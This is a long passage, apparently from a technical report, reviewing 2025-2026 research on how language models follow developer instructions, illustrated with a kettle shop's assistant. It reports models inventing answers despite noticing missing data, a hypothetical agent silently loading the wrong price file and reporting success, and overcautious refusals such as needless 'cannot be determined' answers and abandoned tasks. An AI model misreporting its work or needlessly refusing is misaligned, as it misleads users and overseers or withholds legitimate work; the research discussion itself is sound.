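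The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The process ran on PySyft, which the nonprofit OpenMined wrote to manage how each party submits its code and data, approves what will run and starts the test inside the enclave (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

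| | Model weights | Evaluators' prompts | Model's replies to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Can see | Cannot see | Cannot see |
| AVERI and Singapore's institute | Cannot see | Can see | Can see |

The replies have to be hidden because they can reveal the prompts. An engineer could work out most of a test prompt from a reply that lists three kettles by price and then gives "I don't have that information" for a wattage.

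Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried the method with PySyft in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset. If the protection had failed, it would have exposed nothing confidential. In the 2026 pilot, both the model and the prompts were confidential.

The pilot guards against leakage more fully than OpenAI's internal eval can, because the lab that trains the model never sees the test. A group of developers could use the same method for an outside check of several labs' models. They could collect system prompts like the shop's, write hard cases for each of the six classes, and run them without giving any lab the chance to train on them first.

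An enclave does not improve the test itself, however. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' choice of prompts and their grader, and the evaluators could publish a single average or leave out a class on which the model did badly. A lab could also demand a say in what the evaluators published as a condition of the test, so the parties would need to settle the terms of publication before anyone saw a score. The pilot also ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on security technology from the company whose model they were testing.

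## Required content, prohibitions, order and ranking, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI did not publish scores by class, but outside researchers have tested four of the six classes separately: required content, prohibitions, order and ranking. Their prompts are artificial but mostly public, which makes it easier to work out what went wrong.

### Required content and the keyword test

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested models on far more required content than the shop's single 30-day deadline. In their test, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes a list of exact words, such as "accountability" or "strategy". They raised the number of words from 10 to 500 in steps of ten and ran each step five times on 20 models. If a model listed the words instead of writing a report, they ran the request again.

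The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of the words when the list had 500. The models declined in three ways:

- Threshold decay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then got worse quickly and varied more from run to run.
- Linear decay. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a steady rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended at 53%.
- Exponential decay. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply after a few dozen words and levelled off at between 7% and 15%.

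Both threshold models are reasoning models, which can keep a checklist in their hidden working. Response times fit this explanation. o4-mini, another reasoning model, took 12 seconds with 10 required words and over seven minutes with 250, while GPT-4o, which does not reason, never took much more than 13 seconds. But reasoning was not enough by itself. With 500 required words, DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored 31%, while Grok 3 scored 62% without reasoning.

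Models were more likely to omit words near the end of the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 for short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words, and fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5 above 300 words, when most models were omitting words throughout the list.

They also separated omissions, where the word is absent, from alterations, such as "strategic" in place of "strategy". Omissions became the most common error as the lists grew. At 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out 35 words for each one it altered. The true ratio is probably lower, because the program counted an alteration only if the report contained at least the first 80% of the word's letters. That rule excludes "accountable" in place of "accountability", which the paper gives as an example of an alteration.

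An omission is usually the worse error for a developer. If the shop's assistant writes "a month" instead of "30 days", the customer still learns roughly how long she has, which she wouldn't if the assistant left the deadline out.

These results are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (May 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Arize sells software for monitoring AI products, so it has a commercial interest, but it first re-ran three of the original models and got similar curves. The new models included every word when given 500, and Arize had to build a list of 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% at 5,000, though it dipped at 4,000.

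The new models also failed in new ways. Claude's safety filter rejected some lists because they happened to contain words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Above 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a polite note that the report was impractical. A half-finished report is harder to notice than an empty reply because a developer has to read to the end to find the problem.

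### Why seven constraints can be harder than 500 keywords

Arize concluded that developers can now put around 2,000 instructions in one prompt. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, published three months later, reports evidence against this. It tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. One prompt requires an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, but when given seven constraints, it met all of them less than half the time.

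Part of the difference comes from how success is counted. A report with 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50, so it would score zero if every word were needed to pass. The type of constraint matters more. The table shows how often the 15 models met some of the constraints, first when each was given alone and then averaged over prompts of every length.

| Constraint | Alone | Average over prompts with 1 to 12 constraints |
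|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Use a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Once a model has written "solar", nothing it writes later can break that constraint, whereas it can break a paragraph count up to the last line. IFScale increases the number of constraints of the type models follow most reliably, so its results provide little evidence about how models handle a system prompt that mixes formats, limits and sequences. Arize cautions that its result does not prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long prompt. IFScale's words are also required unconditionally, whereas the shop's assistant must first recognise that a message concerns a return.

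Averaged over all models, the share of single constraints met with k constraints in the prompt closely follows

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint cuts the rate by about 8% of its previous value. At eight constraints, the models met 41% of single constraints and all eight in 5.7% of replies. If every reply had the same chance of success, 41% would give less than 0.1% (0.41⁸). The real figure is higher because the strong models and the easy prompts account for most of the complete successes.

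Researchers disagree about why adding constraints lowers compliance. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the drop to interference between instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested this by measuring how strongly failures on two constraints are related, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. The average over 601 pairs was 0.07. The few pairs near 0.5 depended on the same feature of the reply, such as its number of sentences. There is therefore little sign that particular constraints clash, and separating two that seem to is unlikely to help much. But models follow each constraint less often as others are added, which shows a more general kind of interference.

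The position of a rule has no consistent effect either. In tests with up to 12 constraints in random order, position made almost no difference. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models followed constraints near the start of a list more often, but Gemini and Claude models more often followed those near the end. Nearly all models got worse beyond 15 constraints. A developer who moves an important rule to the top should therefore retest the prompt on the model in use.

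The remedies researchers have tried give modest gains. Telling a model to plan before it writes did not raise the number of constraints it could handle. Asking it to check and correct its reply, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by only one or two. Five attempts improved whole-prompt success by 22 to 24 points at most, less than half of what independent attempts would have given, so the models must often have repeated their mistakes. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that a correction pass added up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* tested rewriting a prompt once and reusing the result, which helped smaller models but was unnecessary for the best ones.

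Having software add required content is often better than relying on the model to include it. The shop's software could add the 30-day sentence to any reply about a return, and the model would only have to label the topic.

### Prohibitions

Avoiding a given word was the easiest constraint in that table, yet developers often complain that models break prohibitions. The constraint was probably easy because the model had little reason to use most of the forbidden words. A ban is much harder to keep when it covers what the model would otherwise write.

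*Semantic Gravity Wells* examined such cases in one small open model by comparing the probability of the forbidden word with and without the ban. Its failures fall into three groups:

- In 27%, the ban made the word more likely. To forbid a word, the prompt has to contain it, and a word in the prompt tends to become more probable in the reply.
- In 40%, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. If a word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it is still the most likely choice.
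- In 33%, the ban lowered the probability only slightly or not at all.

When the model failed, its later layers raised the probability of the forbidden word more than when it complied, and its attention, which brings in information from earlier in the prompt, lowered it less. Failures were rare when the model was unlikely to use the word to begin with, and most of those came from naming the word in the instruction.

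This suggests describing a forbidden thing without naming it, such as "do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris". The paper proposes this but does not test it, and it would not help where the habit is too strong. The shop could replace "Do not tell the customer to contact support" with "End the message once you have answered the question", which also tells the model what to do instead, but it would need to test both versions.

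Another option is to block the forbidden tokens during generation, using the same masking that enforces JSON. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares this with an instruction in the prompt and with altering the model's internal representation of the forbidden word. It tests them on a version of the party game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain others. Blocking guarantees that the exact tokens do not appear, but like a search for the banned words, it misses paraphrases and catches harmless uses.

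Habits from post-training are another cause. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, looked at how people write model answers for training and noticed that they nearly always produce tidy, readable and correct ones. They then wrote instructions that require the opposite. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. One type asks for unusual formatting, such as advice on several points with no bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Another asks for code without comments. These are some of the English scores:

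| Model | All eight types | Unusual formatting | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7% | 68.4% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 72.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6% | 56.6% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 67.2% | 47.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 54.2% | 57.9% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 44.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 40.3% | 21.7% | 85.4% |

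The total is the least useful column for developers, because it includes tasks such as giving a deliberately wrong answer. The other two columns cover bans that products need. A product may have to ban Markdown, for example, because its chat window cannot display it and would show every bullet point as a stray asterisk.

Reasoning helped Qwen3 greatly with formatting but not with code comments. This may be because training data includes plenty of uncommented code, so leaving out comments goes against a weaker habit. Only 41 of the English questions concern formatting, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare models before and after post-training, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The models date from 2025.

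### When earlier replies contradict the rule

A model can also learn a habit within a single conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave models an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 question-and-answer turns in which the assistant appeared to answer "EU" each time. Finally, they asked one more question and checked whether the model followed the instruction or copied the pattern.

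When the required answer was a fixed phrase, the 13 models ranged from Qwen3 235B, which followed the instruction 1% of the time, to Llama 3.3 70B, which followed it 99% of the time, averaged over all conversation lengths. After three replies that contradicted the instruction, only six models still followed it more than half the time. The range was narrower, from 4% to 70%, when the instruction set a task, such as translating into Russian after earlier replies in French. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 10% on fixed phrases and 57% on tasks.

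Camassa and Shiller ran two further tests on three models to find out why tasks were easier than fixed phrases. In one, the model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities". In the other, it wrote a few sentences of facts on a set topic, whatever the question. The labels were as fragile as the fixed phrases, while the varied sentences held up at least as well as the tasks. Varied wording therefore seems to protect a model, rather than attention to the question. A plausible reason is that a model can copy a repeated phrase token by token, but can't copy text that changes every time. A fixed status code in a reply may therefore be more at risk than a tone of voice.

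Some models' compliance depended on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 87% of the time when told to repeat that the earth is round or that it loves being helpful, but 6% when told to repeat the opposite. Reasoning raised compliance from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 on tasks and from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B on fixed phrases, although Hermes sometimes worked out the right answer and then wrote the wrong one.

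Real conversations rarely contain 50 identical violations, and length alone may do no harm. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test with several constraints and several turns, found no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns. Success rose by 0.5 points per turn, within the margin of error. Early violations may matter more. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) followed two models through five turns of developing a research idea. When the prompts put pressure on Gemini Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which it could recall the constraints but broke them rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second. It then rose more slowly, to 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21%. A first violation could have set the pattern for Flash-Lite, though the pressure could also explain the jump.

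If earlier violations do make later ones more likely, a developer can limit the damage by checking each reply before adding it to the conversation history. For example, if the shop's assistant ends a message with "please contact our support team", the software can delete that sentence before sending the history back to the model with the customer's next message. Camassa and Shiller did not test this fix, but it removes the kind of example that led their models to err.

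### Order

Developers use "order" to mean three things. A model may have to carry out steps in sequence, such as checking stock before taking payment. It may have to ask a user questions in sequence, as when the shop's assistant asks for the order number before the email address. Or it may have to arrange the parts of one reply, such as putting the apology before the list of kettles. Most research covers steps within a single prompt.

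*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested instructions that a model has to follow one after another, and found that accuracy fell on the later steps. But later steps can also be harder in themselves. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) removed this complication by keeping the questions the same and changing only the order in which the model had to answer them.

The test uses questions from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each followed by a direction such as "Now Answer Question Number 3". In a linear prompt, each direction points to the next question. In a jumping prompt, it points a fixed number of places ahead and wraps round at the end. With five questions and a jump of two, the correct order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The jump and the number of questions must have no common factor greater than 1, because otherwise the directions would skip some questions. With six questions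 and a jump of two, for example, they would lead from 1 to 3 to 5 and back to 1.

The model had to return only its answers, separated by commas. Prompts had 10 to 300 questions, with an average of 155. The baseline in the table is each model's accuracy when it received the questions one at a time.

| Model | Baseline | Linear | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
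| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |

The models could answer most of the questions, so lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different question in the same prompt. Others came from models that looped, stopped early or gave up. gpt-oss-20b jumped from question 1 to question 80, got stuck on a jazz musician's nickname, concluded that the task was impossible and returned "Unable to comply."

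The marking exaggerates the collapse. If a model skips the third question and answers all the others correctly, every later answer is marked wrong because it is one place out. If the model could write the question number beside each answer, it would lose one mark instead of about 150. The prompts were also far longer than a typical procedure, and nearly all the correct answers in jumping prompts came within the first 20 steps. The experiment therefore shows that these open models lose their place in long sequences, but not that they would fail at the shop's two questions.

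Reicin (2026), in *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, tried to fix the jumping prompts by rewording them. Structured prompts raised the share of questions the models attempted from about 21% to 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%. Getting a model to finish is a separate problem from getting it to keep the order. Models also did about 17% better when they wrote out the route themselves than when the prompt supplied it. Planning may help here because the model has to work out the order before it can follow it, though planning did not help with many simultaneous constraints.

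Software can handle much of the ordering in all three cases. It can send the model one step at a time, waiting for each to succeed before sending the next. The shop's code can leave the email question out of the prompt until it has a valid order number. A schema can fix the order of the fields in a reply. This becomes harder when the order depends on what the customer writes. If she gives her email address and order number in one message, a rigid program may ask for one of them again.

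### Ranking

A ranking instruction can require a model to sort by a value in the prompt, such as the prices in the shop's catalogue, or by a fact it must recall. OpenAI's example, "Sort the response by population count", requires recall if the prompt gives no populations.

Even when a model is given the values, it can put items in the wrong order or leave some out. Suppose the correct list of kettle prices is £24, £32, £45. The reply £32, £24, £45 is complete but misordered, while £32, £45 is in order but omits the cheapest kettle. Both replies list the £32 kettle first, so it wrongly gets the "cheapest" badge. A program that checks only for ascending prices would catch the misordered list but pass the incomplete one.

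Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, scored the two faults separately. The sorting score is

1 − (UP + UN) / 2

where UP is the share of all pairs in the wrong order and UN is the share of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. The faithfulness score is

1 − (I⁺ + I⁻) / 2

where I⁺ and I⁻ are the numbers of added and missing items, each divided by the length of the original list. If the output is a valid list, its total is the average of the two scores.

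In the misordered list of kettles, one of the three pairs and one of the two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, so the sorting score is 0.58. No item is missing, so faithfulness is 1 and the total is 0.79. For the list without the £24 kettle, sorting is 1, faithfulness is 0.83 and the total is 0.92. Both replies harm the shop equally, but the one that omits a product gets the higher total, so a developer should look at both scores as well as the total.

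Herbold gave seven models lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words to sort. On the basic lists, six of the seven scored at least 0.978 for sorting, but several scored much lower for faithfulness. Llama 3.1 scored 0.99 for sorting and 0.71 for faithfulness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.00 and 0.91. These models usually ordered the items they wrote correctly, but they left out items from the original list or added new ones. Most of the seven models also changed some of the long lists that were already sorted. With eight items or fewer, the models did not differ significantly.

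Reasoning helped o3-mini, which had the best overall score of 0.98, but seemed to hurt a version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.52. The DeepSeek model often reasoned for so long that it returned an explanation of sorting, or a formula for the numbers, instead of a list. Both models often sorted numbers written as words by size ("one", "two", "three") instead of alphabetically ("one", "three", "two"), and o3-mini sometimes replaced the words with digits. These errors were partly due to the prompt, which specified Python's usual order for the type of data without mentioning alphabetical order.

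There is little evidence on ranking from 2026. The models Herbold tested are all old now, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. The best recent figure is for alphabetical order, where the success rate fell from 91% when it was the only constraint to 44% on average. This suggests that when a shop's assistant lists three kettles in the wrong order, the rest of the system prompt is a more likely cause than the model's ability to sort.

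When the values are in a database, handing the sort to code removes the fault. It is not enough for the code to sort the model's list, since a kettle that the model left out would still be missing. The model should supply only what the customer wants, such as kettles under £50, and the code should do the rest:

```python
matches = [p for p in catalogue
           if p["type"] == "kettle" and p["price"] < 50]
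matches.sort(key=lambda p: p["price"])
```

The model can still misread the request and search for toasters. Its message can also contradict the list, for example by calling the second kettle the cheapest, unless the model writes the message after receiving the sorted results.

Sorting with code helps less when the model has to recall the values. If it remembers a city's population as 3 million instead of 1 million, even correct code will put the city in the wrong place. SortBench does not test this, because each list contains everything needed to sort it. A developer can supply the figures from a reliable source, or ask the model to write the figure beside each item so that code can sort the items and a person can check the figures. Neither method works for an instruction such as "put the most suitable kettle first", because there is no figure to sort by and the model has to judge what the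 customer needs.

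## Missing data and the instruction to say "I don't know", 2025 to 2026

In the last of the six classes, overconfidence, the model lacks the information it needs but answers anyway, despite the developer's instruction to say "I don't know". Because OpenAI published no scores by class, most of the evidence comes from tests of closely related failures.

### Four ways for data to be missing

The class covers four situations, which differ in how easily the model could notice the problem:

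- A fact that is not in the supplied documents. The customer with the caravan asks for a wattage, and the catalogue has none. The model can establish this only by going through the whole catalogue and finding nothing.
- An input that never arrived. A customer writes "here's a photo of the crack", but the upload failed. The model replies that the crack near the spout looks like transport damage.
- A tool that returned wrong or empty data. The model looks up a toaster while the stock system is down, gets an empty list, and tells the customer that the shop has sold out.
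- A request outside the allowed scope. The shop limits the assistant to kitchen appliances, a customer asks which lawnmower to buy, and the model recommends one.

The missing photo should be the easiest to notice, because the conversation contains no image. The problem with the stock lookup is much harder to notice, because an empty list can also mean that the toaster has sold out. In the lawnmower and capital of Peru examples, there may be no missing data, and the model's mistake is to misjudge or ignore the limit. An agent that doesn't ask its user for a missing detail makes a related mistake, but asking would have supplied that detail.

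### Why marking schemes reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced made-up facts to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. It can learn correct spellings because they recur constantly, but a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary.

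The proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, when half of the examples are true and half are random errors. If a model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate on the yes-or-no task. A model that has never seen a set of birthdays can only guess on the yes-or-no task and gets about half wrong, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A kettle's wattage that is printed on only one retailer's page is the same kind of fact.

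Post-training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know something, but the usual marking discourages this. Most evals give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model assigns a 30% probability to the £24 kettle drawing 2,200 watts, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, and guessing would still score higher on average at 1%.

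Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. IFEval is one of the nine, but it adds little to their argument because requests for a haiku or a summary rarely call for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average

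p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t leaves p − t, so guessing raises the average score only when p is greater than t. The table gives the average score for guessing at two levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Guess at 30% confidence | Guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
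| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

*Nature* published a later version of the argument, with experiments, in April 2026. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They asked the questions once without a scoring rule and once with a note that wrong answers would carry no penalty.

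| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, when told that guessing is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5 mini. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini −5. The last column shows that GPT-5 mini overtook o4-mini once it was allowed to guess, so it had trailed because it declined to guess.

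Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, the remedy cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a lab that chose models by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt set a threshold of 0.5, the remedy raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also helped the other three models.

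However, stating the threshold did not make the models cautious enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" can therefore expect many answers that don't meet that threshold.

The main objection, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that people rarely state a threshold in real prompts, and the right one depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model might also learn to abstain when the prompt states a penalty but keep guessing when it doesn't.

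The shop's sixth rule sets no confidence threshold. It requires the model to decline whenever the catalogue lacks the fact, even if the model is 99% sure of a figure from somewhere else. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore still break the rule.

It is also unclear how much leaderboards contribute to made-up answers. In its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evals do not directly cause them and argues only that evals set the wrong incentives. GPT-5 mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when most leaderboards gave nothing for declining. A lab can evidently train a model to abstain before the leaderboards change, though this lowers the model's published accuracy.

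### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

The largest test of abstention supports part of this account. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, ran 20 models on 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions among them. The questions lacked a definite answer for one of six reasons:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question assumes something false;
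- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background leaves out a necessary detail;
- the user's meaning is unclear.

In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply would be to ask for the weight or explain why it matters. For mathematics and science, the researchers took standard problems and deleted everything before the final question, so a problem about a shopping trip might become just "How much did she spend?"

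Some models abstained almost perfectly on a set of questions nobody knows the answer to, but abstention was close to zero on a medical set. Model size made almost no difference, as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics, which the training was meant to improve. When they let one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or dropped. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

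They also looked at Tülu 3, whose makers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention dropped after the stage that used verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks whether the answer is right. This fits the argument about marking, because such a program normally gives no reward for "I don't know". An earlier stage, in which the model imitated written answers, had already sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing background. The researchers suspect that the examples included few such questions.

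The models had often noticed the problem, since they expressed doubt in their written reasoning, but they still gave a definite final answer, sometimes with an invented figure to fill the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models could recognise unsolvable mathematics problems internally without saying so.

Most of *AbstentionBench* measures what models do by default, without an instruction to abstain, so a model that guesses hasn't broken one. In one experiment closer to a developer's situation, a system prompt described when not to answer. This raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant rise in needless abstentions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The grader, a small Llama model, was right about 88% of a hand-marked sample, so small differences in the scores mean little.

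OpenAI reported a simpler test in *Introducing GPT-5* in August 2025. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The test is easy to mark because any value a model gives for a chart it never received is invented. Both models reason before they reply, so reasoning does not necessarily lead a model to guess, and what the training rewards probably matters more.

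A model can also mishandle a missing input by failing to report it. Suppose the shop's developer asks a coding agent to load the December price file, which isn't in the folder. The agent loads November's file instead and reports that it has updated the prices. No figure in the report is false, but without anyone knowing, the shop now sells at last month's prices.

### Wrong data from a tool

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied tools that return wrong data without the error message a missing file usually produces. For example, an API might ignore a filter whose name is slightly wrong, count every record and report success. When they sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, 11 failed in this way at least once. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned a count of 2,921,148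 when the correct count was 4,225.

The main experiment used a catalogue of 400 invented laboratory records. The model had to find how many records met two or three conditions, such as having passed quality control and coming from a tumour. The catalogue returned only a number. In the runs with a fault, that number was usually wrong, and repeating the query returned the same number.

Three frontier models, versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, gave a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted runs. Seven open models averaged 74.0%. Nobody had told the models to doubt the catalogue, and no single response revealed the fault. The figures therefore measure how often a wrong number from a tool reaches the user under these conditions, rather than how often models disobey instructions.

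Extra queries can reveal the fault. Suppose the shop stocks 40 toasters, of which 12 are red. The counts of red and non-red toasters should be 12 and 28, which add up to 40. If the API ignores the colour, it returns 40 for both queries, and the total is 80.

Dip and colleagues tried several ways of using this check. In some, the model had to run it, and in others the harness (the software around the model that carries out its tool calls) ran it. The first three columns of figures give the share of faulted runs that ended in a wrong count, and the last gives the average share of right answers when there was no fault.

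| Safeguard | Sol, wrong | Terra, wrong | Luna, wrong | Right, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Model must run the check itself | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| Harness runs it and warns the model | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
| Warning, plus permission to say "cannot be determined" | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Harness withholds the failed count | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

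A warning was enough to correct Sol, but it had no effect on Luna and little on the open models, which still gave wrong counts 70.1% of the time. About 40% of the wrong answers given after a warning mentioned the warning, so in those cases the models, like those in *AbstentionBench*, identified the problem but answered anyway.

Permission to abstain cut the open models' wrong counts from 70.1% to 18.2%, but only when combined with the warning. Individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When a prompt advised caution and allowed the models to abstain but came with no check, 73.3% of counts were still wrong. The shop's instruction to say "I don't have that information" will therefore do little to prevent wrong answers when the stock system is faulty, unless the model is also warned that the stock figure is suspect.

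Withholding the count worked best because the model no longer had a wrong number to report. But the model rarely gave the right number either. With the open models, 95.8% of faulted runs ended in "cannot be determined". Dip and colleagues devised six more types of fault after finishing the method. On these, the harness cut wrong counts only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults leave the sums consistent.

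### False answers and needless refusals

Telling the frontier models to run the check cut their average rate of wrong answers from 70.2% to 4.5%. But when the catalogue worked properly, right answers also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. The prompt had told the models to run the check or else answer that the count could not be determined, and Dip and colleagues infer that the models mostly gave that answer instead of running the check. The biotechnology company Genentech, where these runs took place, does not release the logs, so the inference remains untested. Some models may instead have tried the check and got it wrong.

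Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the tool fails. Take 1,000 questions and a catalogue that fails on 1% of them. At the rates above, the instruction to check would prevent about 7 wrong counts among the 10 faulted questions and lose about 710 right answers among the other 990. It would be worth using only if a wrong count did more than 100 times as much harm as a right one did good. If the catalogue fails on 25% of questions, the instruction prevents about 164 wrong counts and loses about 538 right answers, so a ratio of a little over three is enough. (This leaves out the few right answers that models give despite a fault and any wrong ones they give without it.)

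No single score suits every developer. Accuracy favours a model that always guesses, while the rate of wrong answers favours one that never answers. A combined score needs a penalty for wrong answers, and the right penalty depends on how the model is used. If the shop's assistant needlessly says "I don't have that information", the shop may lose the sale of a £24 kettle. If it invents a wattage, a customer trips the supply in her caravan. A pharmacy using the same model to answer questions about doses would set a far higher penalty.

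Researchers who study abstention usually report two figures instead: coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Dip and colleagues estimated both for the open models, with faults in a quarter of runs. Without a safeguard, the models answered 90% of questions, and 24.6% of those answers were wrong. When the harness withheld failed counts, they answered 67%, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

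Labs can move a model along this scale in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without badly damaging accuracy, especially in larger models. But the lab must still choose one balance for all its customers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to make that choice after training. The model learns to give a confidence figure with each answer, and an answer counts only if the figure reaches a chosen threshold. The pharmacy could then set the threshold at 0.95 and the kettle shop at 0.7.

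A developer can measure both kinds of error by asking each test question twice, once with the necessary fact in the catalogue and once without it. Suppose the shop runs 100 such pairs, and the model gives the correct wattage in 96 of the catalogues that list it and invents one in 15 of those that don't. If a new system prompt cuts the 15 to 3, the developer would still need to check whether the 96 has fallen before using it.

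## Training models on the failures, 2025 to 2026

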